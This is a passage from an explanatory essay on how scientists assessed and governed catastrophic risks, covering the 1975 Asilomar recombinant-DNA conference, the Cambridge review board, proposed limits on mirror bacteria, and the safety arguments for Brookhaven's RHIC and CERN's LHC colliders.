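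Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose a harmful organism would escape about once a month, and strict procedures halve that rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures prevent half the illness, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay its destruction by about a month. Partial containment helps against harms that people can survive and learn from, but it does little against a catastrophe that takes only one escape, unless it makes escape extremely rare.

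It is also unclear whether the scientists would have stopped the field if the evidence had looked worse. They had shown they could postpone a few experiments for a few months. Giving up most of a promising science would have been a much larger sacrifice, and a significant minority at the meeting believed on principle that nobody should constrain research.

Grace found Asilomar only a partly encouraging precedent for AI. In both cases the danger was fairly new, hard to assess and difficult to learn about by trial and error. But eminent biologists led the response to recombinant DNA, while in 2015 AI researchers seldom led work on AI risk. Asilomar also dealt with experiments that people could already do, and Baltimore told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

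### Questions that were not on the agenda

The organisers excluded biological weapons and human genetic engineering, and gave little attention to commercial use or the long-term effects of altering plants and animals. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, complained that same year that the meeting had not explicitly considered that the research might lead to larger-scale engineering of the planet's plants and animals, and ultimately of people (reprinted in Inf'OGM, 2025, a French publication critical of genetic engineering). The historian Charles Weiner wrote that Asilomar had concentrated "on the means, not the ends" (quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, 2025).

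Some of these omissions had reasons. The problem of biological weapons seemed largely settled because an international treaty had banned them, though some states went on to defy it. Even so, genetic engineering has not been the main problem with biological weapons. Baltimore said in 2015 that natural organisms still made more promising weapons than engineered ones. He thought worry about recombinant DNA had probably drawn attention away from the natural ones.

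Asilomar's neglect of commerce is harder to excuse. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled on their first day of trading in October 1980. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, objected that the organisers had considered only the hazards of experiments that scientists themselves wanted to do, and so had ignored both companies and people who might misuse the methods. Companies did follow the guidelines voluntarily, though nobody at Asilomar had arranged for this, and Grace reports that they did so more rigorously than most universities. The companies had money to spend on safety and strong incentives to avoid an accident.

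Critics also argued that limiting the agenda to how to stop bacteria escaping kept scientists in charge, since biologists are the obvious people to answer that question. They have no special authority on whether society wants the technology. The lawyer Alexander Capron told the meeting, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments." He called that a social decision.

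Several details support the critics' suspicion. Both critics and participants have said that the scientists acted in large part to avoid outside regulation. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers declined to publish the minority view at length. Krimsky suggests that the organisers feared visible disagreement would invite others to take control. Time reported that the NIH later angered opponents by choosing David Hogness to lead the subcommittee drafting its guidelines while he was inserting fragments of fruit-fly DNA into bacteria.

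Self-interest could also bias scientists' judgment of risk less deliberately. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose phone call to Berg had started the debate, admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work.

Berg and Baltimore defend the narrow question and credit it for the meeting's success. Scientists from many countries could compare evidence about plasmids and containment and agree on rules in three and a half days, but they could not have settled the ethics of altering human genes in that time, or perhaps ever. Both men think this kind of conference doesn't suit disputes that aren't mainly scientific, and they cite stem cell research, where a similar attempt failed.

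This is a good defence of holding a narrow meeting, but it doesn't explain why no wider meeting followed, or why the organisers fought so hard against legislators who wanted to consider the issues it left out. The organisers' success also made these omissions more serious, because other governments and institutions took Asilomar as a model for deciding what to do about a new science.

### Seven residents of Cambridge

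The widest local challenge to the scientists' control came in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for higher-risk genetic research, and some of its own biologists objected. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH published its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing at city hall. He said that whatever the research produced, "all of us stand to be affected by the outcome".

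In July the city council voted five to four for a three-month pause on work that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to *Current Opinion* by Science for the People, an activist group that opposed the research. The council later extended the pause by another three months. It also created an Experimentation Review Board. The city manager considered dividing its seats among supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but decided to appoint people who had taken neither side.

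The seven members included a nurse who was also a nun, an engineer, a physician, a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, and a professor of urban policy. Talbot says none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They met twice a week for about four months and acted like a jury. They visited laboratories, heard more than 75 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel prizewinner who opposed the work.

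The board agreed unanimously that the research should continue under the NIH guidelines and some additional restrictions. These included a city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, neither of which federal rules required (*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, Issues in Science and Technology). Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed. In February 1977 he joined the rest of the council in voting for the ordinance (*DNA Is Here to Stay*, The Harvard Crimson).

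The episode suggests that people other than specialists could judge the safety of this work. Given time and access to both sides, seven residents reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts and added a way to check that laboratories complied. Their rules did not drive the industry away either. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city, although Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of them under almost any rules.

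The board brought in different judges, but like Asilomar, it mainly considered whether the experiments would endanger the public and left the larger ethical questions open. Its authority also ended at the city limits. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the people most exposed to a local hazard have a strong claim to control it, but that organisms do not stop at municipal boundaries. Harvard's biologists could have done the work elsewhere if Cambridge had banned it, and a dangerous microbe that escaped from Harvard could also have infected people who had no vote in Cambridge.

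Berg disliked this kind of politics and travelled to council meetings and public forums to argue against local restrictions. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, by contrast, describes the scientists' self-policing as a small part of a much larger process and credits the long public negotiations with making the research trustworthy.

### Asilomar again, and mirror organisms

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. They discussed much of what the first meeting had left out, including biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and the use of AI in biology. Some still thought the guest list too narrow. One participant wrote, in an account published by GMWatch, that most of those present effectively worked in biotechnology. During the meeting, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*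 (2025) reported that civil society groups had issued an open statement against scientists regulating themselves.

Over the following three months, the participants drafted and endorsed 27 separate "entreaties", or appeals, rather than a joint statement, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Each entreaty needed support from only 10 per cent of attendees. One condemned biological weapons, and another proposed ways of judging the hazards of releasing organisms on purpose. The NIH turned the first conference's recommendations into grant conditions within a day, but no funding agency has done the same with the entreaties. The contrast suggests that Berg and Baltimore were right about the drawbacks of a broad agenda.

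Voluntary restraint is harder now, as one example from the discussions shows. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left out the sequences of viruses that infect people. Within a month of publication, a user had put that material back and posted the resulting model online. In 1974 Berg's group needed the cooperation of a few laboratories, whereas now anyone with a copy of a model and enough computing power can undo its developers' precautions.

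The closest current use of the 1974 method concerns mirror organisms. The molecules of life come in mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It might function normally, but immune systems, predators and viruses that recognise molecules by shape could fail to detect or attack it. If it could also find enough food, it might spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop it.

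Nobody has made a mirror cell. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards making one, argued in *Science* that nobody should do so unless compelling new evidence showed that mirror organisms would be safe. They asked funders not to support attempts to create them, but did not oppose research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. An international conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris discussed the risks in June 2025, and a 2026 US policy on dangerous biological research covers mirror organisms.

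In 2024, as in 1974, people with the relevant skills warned of the danger and named a particular kind of experiment to avoid. The 2024 group acted much earlier in the technology's development, since it thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. Asilomar had ended the first pause by letting most work resume behind suitable barriers, but the 2024 group advised against making mirror bacteria even with built-in biological containment, because one failure might be irreversible. It was asking for a smaller immediate sacrifice than Berg had, because laboratories in 1974 already had the plasmids and were waiting to use them, whereas no company yet sells a product that depends on a mirror bacterium.

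## How did Brookhaven's panel argue that its collider was safe?

Brookhaven had already built the RHIC collider when newspapers reported that it might be dangerous. The machine would collide gold nuclei at almost the speed of light, briefly melting them into quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons and neutrons. In 1999 a panel of four physicists concluded that these collisions could not cause a catastrophe. They argued partly from theory and partly from cosmic rays, which have been striking the Moon and one another for billions of years. Eight months later they revised their report and no longer treated the cosmic-ray evidence as sufficient reassurance.

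### A letter to a magazine

In March 1999, *Scientific American* published an article about RHIC that alarmed some readers. Walter Wagner wrote to ask whether the collisions could create a miniature black hole that would swallow the Earth. His own calculations indicated that they could not, but he said he might have made a mistake. Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, replied in the July issue that black holes were not a credible danger. He added that RHIC might conceivably produce strangelets, and he raised the worry that one might convert the matter around it like "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. He considered that disaster implausible too. *Re: Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (Held 1999), a message to a physics mailing list, reproduces the exchange and some of what followed.

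On 18 July the London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* reports that Brookhaven received letters, calls and emails from as far away as Pakistan and Australia. One reporter asked whether the collider had made a black hole that swallowed the plane in which John F. Kennedy Jr had just died.

John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, replied on 19 July that there was "no chance" of disaster, and announced that he had asked experts for a comprehensive report on the safety arguments. A member of the public wrote to the laboratory to ask why he needed the report if there was no chance. Marburger told *Newsday* that he had decided several weeks earlier to commission a paper on why the wilder speculation was not credible, so he clearly expected the experts to reject it. In his instructions, he asked them to collect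 the arguments that addressed the safety of each scenario, but did not mention looking for new dangers.

Robert Jaffe, who ran MIT's Center for Theoretical Physics and had helped develop the theory of strangelets, chaired the panel. The other members were Wilczek, Wit Busza of MIT and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. They finished their report in late September, about ten weeks after Marburger's statement. Brookhaven announced it on 6 October, two days after celebrating the collider's commissioning, in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999).

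Johnson says in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that three of the panel's four members were experimental physicists who planned to work at RHIC and later did. The correct number is probably two, since Jaffe and Wilczek were theorists. But all four had grants from the Department of Energy, which owned the collider, as Jaffe and colleagues disclosed on the first page of their report. Jaffe had also given his verdict in advance, telling *Newsday* in July that the idea of a strangelet catastrophe was "preposterous".

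### Too little gravity for a black hole

The panel began by distinguishing total energy from energy density. A baseball hit by a major-league batter carries far more energy than two colliding gold nuclei, but it spreads that energy over a huge number of atoms. A collision can do something new only if it concentrates its energy in a tiny volume. Other accelerators had already smashed individual quarks and gluons together at higher energies than RHIC would reach. RHIC would differ by colliding hundreds of quarks at once, over a larger volume.

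Matter becomes a black hole when gravity at its surface is so strong that light cannot escape. Physicists measure how close a mass M within a radius R is to that point with the ratio 2GM/Rc², where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The ratio is 1 for a black hole. The panel assumed that all of a collision's energy ended up in the smallest region the collision could define, ignored everything that would resist collapse, and reported a ratio of 10⁻²². The panel's listed values for M and R give about 10⁻³³, so the published figure seems to contain an error, but a harmless one because it overstates the strength of gravity.

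A second ratio, for quantum effects, measures how likely the colliding particles are to emit a graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. At RHIC it is about 10⁻³⁴. Both ratios are so far below 1 that the panel saw no point in refining them. It also dismissed the idea that any foreseeable collider would produce a ratio close to 1. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) calls that assurance substantially mistaken in light of the later debate about the LHC.

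### Could empty space collapse?

The second fear concerned the vacuum. In modern physics, empty space has a structure and may be able to exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state is not the most stable, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a more stable one. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

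The panel admitted that theory alone could not give a firm answer here, because physicists knew too little about how forces behave at higher energies. It relied instead on the cosmic-ray argument, which holds that collider collisions are safe because similar ones have occurred naturally in vast numbers without disaster. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had applied this argument to the vacuum in 1983. They counted the collisions in our past light cone, the places and times from which an effect travelling at the speed of light could have reached us by now. About 10⁴⁷ of those collisions were between iron nuclei with at least RHIC's energy.

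RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If 10⁴⁷ natural collisions have not set off a collapse, the chance that 2 × 10¹¹ more will do so is at most about 2 × 10¹¹ divided by 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶. This figure is a risk bound, an upper limit on the true probability, which may well be zero.

The bound for gold is weaker. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and both nuclei in a collision have to be heavy, which cuts the number of collisions by a factor of about 10¹⁰. Jaffe and colleagues give the resulting bound as 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Nobody had measured such heavy nuclei in cosmic rays at RHIC's energies, so the panel extrapolated from lower energies, but the estimate could be wrong by many powers of ten without causing concern. Critics have since objected that observers can exist only where no such collapse has happened.

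### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

The panel spent most of its report on strangelets. Protons and neutrons contain up and down quarks. Strange quarks are heavier and normally decay into them. However, two quarks of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so packing many up and down quarks together forces some of them into high-energy states. Mixing in strange quarks may lower the total energy. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that this might make strange matter more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into it spontaneously, because many of their quarks would have to change at once.

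A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel other nuclei, gather electrons and behave like an unusual atom. A negatively charged one would attract a nucleus and absorb it, becoming larger and positively charged. If strange matter were most stable with a negative charge, the strangelet would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. The panel knew of no absolute barrier to this growth.

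Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, described how the process could end. Once a strangelet weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would fall to the centre of the Earth. It might then keep absorbing matter until the whole planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

For any of this to happen at RHIC, four conditions would have to hold together:

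1. **Strange matter is stable in bulk**, without the crushing pressure inside a neutron star. The panel thought this unlikely but not impossible, and searches had found no strange matter anywhere.
2. **Very small strangelets last long enough to come to rest in matter.** Surface effects make small lumps less stable, as they do for light nuclei, and a collision could make only small ones.
3. **A heavy-ion collision can produce one.**
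4. **The stable form has a negative charge.** Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would be neutral. Because strange quarks are heavier, they should be slightly scarcer, which leaves a positive charge.

The panel put most weight on the third condition. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. In experiments at lower energies, each additional proton or neutron made a clump in the debris about fifty times rarer, and the panel assumed that each strange quark would make it a further five times rarer. A negative strangelet about as heavy as 20 protons would need 22 strange quarks. On these assumptions, it would appear once in about 10⁴⁶ collisions, which gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's lifetime.

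This number is an estimate, unlike the cosmic-ray figures, and it assumes that strangelets would form roughly as light nuclei do. The panel also considered another mechanism, in which a cooling plasma emits particles that carry away antiquarks, leaving a surplus of strange quarks. It judged this very unlikely at RHIC because the hottest part of the debris would contain too few protons and neutrons and would expand too fast.

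Jaffe and colleagues argued that a catastrophe would require several independent theoretical arguments to be wrong at once. But the arguments about stability, size and charge are not fully independent, because they all depend on approximate models of how quarks behave in dense matter. An error in those models could weaken all three, and the panel itself said that physicists' ability to predict such complicated phenomena was imperfect. The production argument rests much more on measurements, which is a good reason to trust it most.

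### What the Moon's survival proves

The panel also wanted evidence that depended less on theory, so it looked to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it and plenty of iron in its surface. Energetic iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei there about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second, so every few seconds the Moon undergoes as many collisions as were planned for RHIC's whole lifetime. Over five billion years that makes about 10²⁸ collisions, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

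Most of these collisions have much less energy than RHIC's, and they involve iron instead of gold. RHIC's two beams also meet head-on at equal speeds, so a strangelet could form almost at rest and survive. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, so most of the debris flies forward, and a fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei.

The panel therefore had to assume how fast strangelets would travel and how often they would survive. It also had to decide which natural collisions were similar enough to RHIC's to count. The table shows the resulting bounds on the probability of a catastrophe during RHIC's ten-year life. Kent converted the results in the first version of the panel's report into probabilities.

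| Collisions on the Moon that count as similar | Bound from the first version | Bound from the revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at the lower energies of older accelerators | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold with iron, at those lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound | No useful bound |

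The bounds get weaker as the natural collisions more closely resemble the planned ones. The panel took the top row most seriously, because theory suggested that lower energies were better for making strangelets and that iron was a fair substitute for gold. The strongest supposedly empirical bound therefore depends on the theory it was meant to back up.

### Evidence from exploding stars

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, theorists at CERN, distrusted the argument from the Moon. It fails if strangelets form only at rest relative to a collision's center of mass, because then none of those made on the Moon would survive. So they used a natural equivalent of a collider, the occasional head-on collisions in deep space between cosmic rays of nearly equal energy.

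They began with p, the unknown probability that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous slow strangelet. They then estimated how many similar collisions between heavy nuclei had occurred in our galaxy over ten billion years. Slow strangelets would drift with the surrounding gas, and some would end up in newly forming stars. A star with the mass of the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so the chance that it contains a strangelet is about 10¹⁶ × p.

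The strangelet would then convert the star and release enough energy to look like a supernova, an exploding star. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, strangelets would cause about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p such explosions a year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could cause at most half of these without anyone noticing, so p must be below about 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk over ten years is below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

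They also considered stars that burn up too slowly to look like supernovae. Such stars would make galaxies brighter than they are, and even on very pessimistic assumptions the bound becomes only a hundred times weaker. But for the lead collisions planned at the LHC, their safety margin was about 50,000 times smaller than for RHIC, and they advised CERN to find a better argument.

They concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent told them in January 2000 that this was wrong. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, RHIC would be expected to produce about one dangerous strangelet in that time. The bound therefore excludes a high chance of destroying the Earth early in the period, but not over the whole period.

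### How to get round both arguments

Each bound fails if strangelets have certain unlucky properties. Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and listed these properties in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

The Moon's survival provides no useful bound if only collisions between very heavy nuclei make strangelets in significant numbers, or if strangelets form only at rest in the middle of the collision. The panel called the second assumption bizarre, but Kent pointed out that the first is enough on its own.

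The supernova bound has a different weakness. A strangelet must survive for millions of years in space before it becomes part of a star, whereas one made at RHIC would need only about a ten-millionth of a second to reach solid matter and start growing. Strangelets with lifetimes between those limits could be dangerous on Earth but would decay in space before reaching a star. The panel conceded this gap but thought the scenario contrived, because it estimated that unstable strangelets would last no longer than about a ten-millionth of a second.

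Kent found other ways for the bound to fail. Strangelets might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the most common element in space, but not after absorbing heavier nuclei. Strangelets might also break up at lower speeds than Dar and colleagues had assumed, and a breakup speed ten times lower would make the bound a thousand times weaker. Dar and colleagues had themselves considered another possibility, that strange matter might stop being stable at about the mass of the Earth, leaving stars with small strange cores that nobody could detect. They calculated that this would require the constants of nature to match to about one part in 10⁴⁹.

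Jaffe and colleagues replied that finding a loophole in a bound does not make a catastrophe more likely. That is true, and Kent did not argue that the risk was large. But an empirical bound is meant to be a safeguard in case the theory is wrong, and it can't be one if it relies on the theory to close its loopholes. Kent seems right that, as a general rule, anyone who claims a risk is below one in a hundred million must be at least that confident in every assumption behind the claim, and neither group tried to show that it was.

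### Two versions of one report

In the first version, from autumn 1999, the panel treated the evidence from nature as conclusive. It wrote that if RHIC produced one dangerous strangelet, there would be about 10¹⁷ of them on the Moon, and it called that number a safety factor. It said that the weaker bounds in the second and third rows of the table left "a comfortable margin of error", and that the supernova limit was a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for RHIC to be safe.

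That required value was one dangerous strangelet in the collider's lifetime, so the panel had measured its safety margins from a machine that was expected to destroy the Earth. Kent suspects that the panel was confused about what it had excluded. By its figures for iron collisions at RHIC's energy, if the collider were going to make one dangerous strangelet, about 10,000 would already have formed on the Moon, which could not have survived. But if the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, about one would have formed there on average, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of escaping. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

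Kent put these criticisms to the panel, which issued a revised version in May 2000. The recalculated bounds from the Moon were ten times stronger, yet the panel claimed much less for them. It dropped the phrase about a comfortable margin, said it was not setting an acceptable limit, and acknowledged that the supernova argument would fail if strangelets were short-lived. It conceded that worst-case assumptions left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. In 1999 the panel had also presented earlier accelerator experiments, which had found no strangelets in up to about a billion collisions, as relevant because their conditions resembled RHIC's, but it now said that these searches were too small to show that RHIC was safe.

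The revision reached the same conclusion, but the panel now wrote that it did not consider the cosmic-ray analyses central to its case, and that basic physics ruled out a dangerous strangelet even without them. Kent accepted that this position might be defensible and called the revision an adequate scientific response, but objected that it was "not the case that was originally made and publicised".

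As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. Press coverage had relied on it too. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (January 2000) repeated the first version's conclusion and the claim about 500 million years. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to tell the public that the argument had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original report.

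This procedural complaint holds even if the panel was right about the physics. The revision came out before the first collisions in the summer of 2000, so officials could have considered the new argument, and they might well have approved it. But they would have been relying on four physicists' confidence in a chain of theory, rather than on the claim that similar collisions had already happened in nature without harm.

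### RHIC in operation

After the collider started running, the STAR Collaboration searched 61 million of the most head-on gold collisions for strangelets and found none (*Strangelet Search in AuAu Collisions at 200 GeV*). This limits heavier strangelets to at most a few per million such collisions. The result agrees with the panel's theory but is far too weak to confirm a probability like 10⁻³⁵.

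Brookhaven later also ran the collider at much lower energies and with more intense beams. The panel had cited RHIC's high energy as reassuring, because it expected strangelets to be more common at lower energies. Older experiments had already covered some of that lower range. Dar and colleagues estimated that RHIC would have needed a century to match the number of collisions in one CERN experiment with lead. But that experiment used a stationary target, so any strangelets from the middle of a collision would have been moving fast, and the experiment could not rule out the slow ones that had worried Dar and colleagues.

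## Why did CERN's safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider change?

The argument changed because new theoretical work twice weakened a premise it depended on. In 1999 the RHIC panel said no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2003 a CERN study accepted that the LHC might make black holes, but argued they would evaporate almost immediately. By 2008 two physicists had worked out what would happen if the black holes didn't evaporate, and concluded from the survival of certain dense stars that the Earth would still be safe.

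### Extra dimensions and evaporation

The RHIC panel had assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas, and separately Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, showed that the LHC might make black holes if space has more than three dimensions. Giddings suggested a rate of one per second, according to *The Black Hole Case*.

Gravity between particles is extremely weak compared with electrical forces, possibly because it spreads into extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. If so, gravity would be far stronger at distances shorter than those dimensions, and two quarks colliding in the LHC might get close enough to form a black hole. The black hole would weigh at most about 15,000 times as much as a proton.

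CERN's director-general asked six physicists, one of them from CERN, to study the LHC's safety. In their 2003 report, they conceded that the collider would produce black holes if the new theory was right, but they found no conceivable risk because the black holes would rapidly disappear through Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had argued in 1974 that pairs of particles form at the edge of a black hole, and that one of each pair can escape while the other falls in, causing the black hole to lose mass. Smaller black holes are hotter and radiate faster, so a microscopic one should vanish almost instantly.

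Nobody has observed Hawking radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Hawking's derivation uses waves of such high frequency that known physics may not apply to them. But Unruh also told the *New York Times* that physics would "really, really have to be weird" for black holes to last, and in 2007 he called the effect "almost certainly right" despite its shaky derivation. Even so, CERN's safety case now rested on one untested prediction, and a leading expert had said that its proof was incomplete.

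If black holes did not evaporate, the danger depended on how fast they grew. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, calculated that one might consume the Earth in little more than five years. CERN did not reply formally, but it posted comments by Hermann Nicolai, a gravity specialist at a Max Planck institute, who considered the argument invalid.

### Three layers of protection

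Giddings then worked with Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist, for nine months on a much fuller calculation. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), they made a series of arguments, each on the assumption that the previous one had failed.

The physicists first argued that any black hole the collider made would decay, which they thought certain enough to show safety on its own. Even without Hawking's derivation, quantum mechanics allows any decay that no conservation law forbids. A black hole made from quarks and gluons has no conserved property that ordinary particles lack, so it should be able to turn back into them. The physicists expected this to take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

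Suppose black holes are stable anyway. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. A charged object loses energy as it passes through matter, at a well-measured rate that does not depend on what is inside it. Cosmic rays would already have made many such black holes. The Earth would have stopped those with masses up to about 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and the Sun would have stopped heavier ones, yet both have lasted for billions of years.

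A black hole might lose its charge, though. Its strong electric field could create pairs of charged particles, and the black hole could absorb the ones that cancel its charge. This relies on nearly the same physics as Hawking radiation, so it would be strange for one to happen without the other. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allows this, but they could not strictly exclude it. They therefore devoted the last layer of their argument to black holes that are both stable and neutral.

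### Why speed matters

Like the strangelets considered for the Moon, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly forward at nearly the speed of light. If it were neutral, it would interact with matter only through gravity, so it would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth and then continue into space. The Sun could not stop it either.

Black holes from the LHC's head-on collisions could emerge slowly. Giddings and Mangano calculated that most would still exceed the 11 kilometres per second needed to escape the Earth, but they assumed that some would stay. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is therefore no evidence about neutral black holes, the kind the critics feared most.

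A trapped black hole would begin far smaller than a proton and grow only by absorbing matter within its reach. Extra dimensions would strengthen its gravity and extend that reach, but only to distances not much larger than the dimensions themselves. Beyond that, it would have only ordinary gravity, which is very weak for such a small mass. The more extra dimensions there are, the smaller each one has to be. If there are eight or more dimensions in total, counting time as one, the extra ones are smaller than an atom, and the black hole would grow beyond the range of the stronger gravity while still microscopic.

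Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star. The table gives their results.

| Total dimensions, including time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time a dense star could survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5, with the extra one strongly curved | About 300,000 years | A few thousand years for a white dwarf |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A similar time for a white dwarf |
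| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years, depending on the black hole's mass | About 80 million years for a white dwarf, once it has trapped a black hole |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years for a neutron star, once it has trapped a black hole |

With seven or more dimensions, the Sun would reach the end of its life, in about five billion years, before a black hole could consume the Earth. With five or six, the black hole would consume the Earth first, and the paper calls those times "too short to provide comfortable constraints". The safety argument therefore needed natural objects that could stop a fast neutral black hole.

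White dwarfs can do this. They are dead stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. If the LHC could make neutral black holes in five to seven dimensions, cosmic rays would leave thousands of them inside a suitable white dwarf within ten million years. This holds even if the cosmic rays consist entirely of iron nuclei, the least favourable case. However, a strong magnetic field makes cosmic rays lose energy before they reach the star's surface. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for heavy white dwarfs with weak fields and listed eight, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

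The evidence from white dwarfs matters most in five or six dimensions, where its margin is also widest. In those cases a black hole would destroy a white dwarf in only thousands of years, yet the youngest stars on the list are about 100 million years old. In seven dimensions the younger stars provide little margin, but a black hole would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* points out that data on five of the eight stars came from a single 2007 paper, and Giddings and Mangano themselves noted a lower estimate for the mass of the oldest. The argument could still hold without several of these stars, though, because in five or six dimensions one well-measured old star would be enough.

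Neutron stars are much denser than white dwarfs and could trap black holes in all the cases considered, but their magnetic fields are hundreds of times stronger and drain energy from incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays would hit the companion star and make neutral black holes, which could reach the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. Giddings and Mangano also considered neutrinos, which the field would not affect because they have no charge. These arguments depended on the makeup of the highest-energy cosmic rays and on neutrinos that nobody had yet detected, so they treated neutron stars as extra support.

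### Who checked the work in 2008

CERN's management set up a Safety Assessment Group in 2007 after questions from journalists and the public. Mangano was a member, so he helped write both the main technical paper and the official report that relied on it.

Sources disagree about the group's other ties to CERN. Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008) and *The Black Hole Case* both describe all five members as "of CERN". The title page of *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) lists four of them in CERN's theory division and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. The descriptions differ because a revised version in September 2008 removed Tkachev's CERN affiliation, according to a footnote in *The Black Hole Case*. Another of his papers from that year lists CERN as his institution, so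 he probably had ties to both. Giddings worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, but in 2006 CERN had approved him for a visiting post, which he held in 2009.

In 2008, Ellis and colleagues still expected any black holes to decay before they reached the detector walls. They used the paper by Giddings and Mangano to argue that the Earth would be safe even if this were wrong. *The Black Hole Case* therefore goes too far when it also lists the evaporation argument as "abandoned" by 2008.

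The group also had better evidence about strangelets than the RHIC panel had in 1999, because RHIC had run for several years. The mix of particles from its gold collisions matched a thermal model at about 1.6 trillion degrees, far too hot for strangelets to form easily. The surplus of protons and neutrons over their antiparticles, which a strangelet would need, was also less dense than in lower-energy experiments. Both findings implied that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same model described the results. This supported the earlier panel's use of iron collisions on the Moon as a substitute for gold collisions.

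The president of the CERN Council, which represents the member states, asked for an independent opinion on the group's work. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee formed a panel of five physicists, including the Nobel prizewinner Gerard 't Hooft, to examine the report and the technical paper. None of them had written either document. The full committee discussed and endorsed the panel's findings in its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*.

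The committee's review was a second check, which Brookhaven's review did not have. However, the committee regularly advises CERN on its scientific programme, so its members were independent of the authors but not of the laboratory. CERN also kept the technical paper private until the committee had finished. Outside physicists first saw it in June 2008, and CERN planned to start the machine that August.

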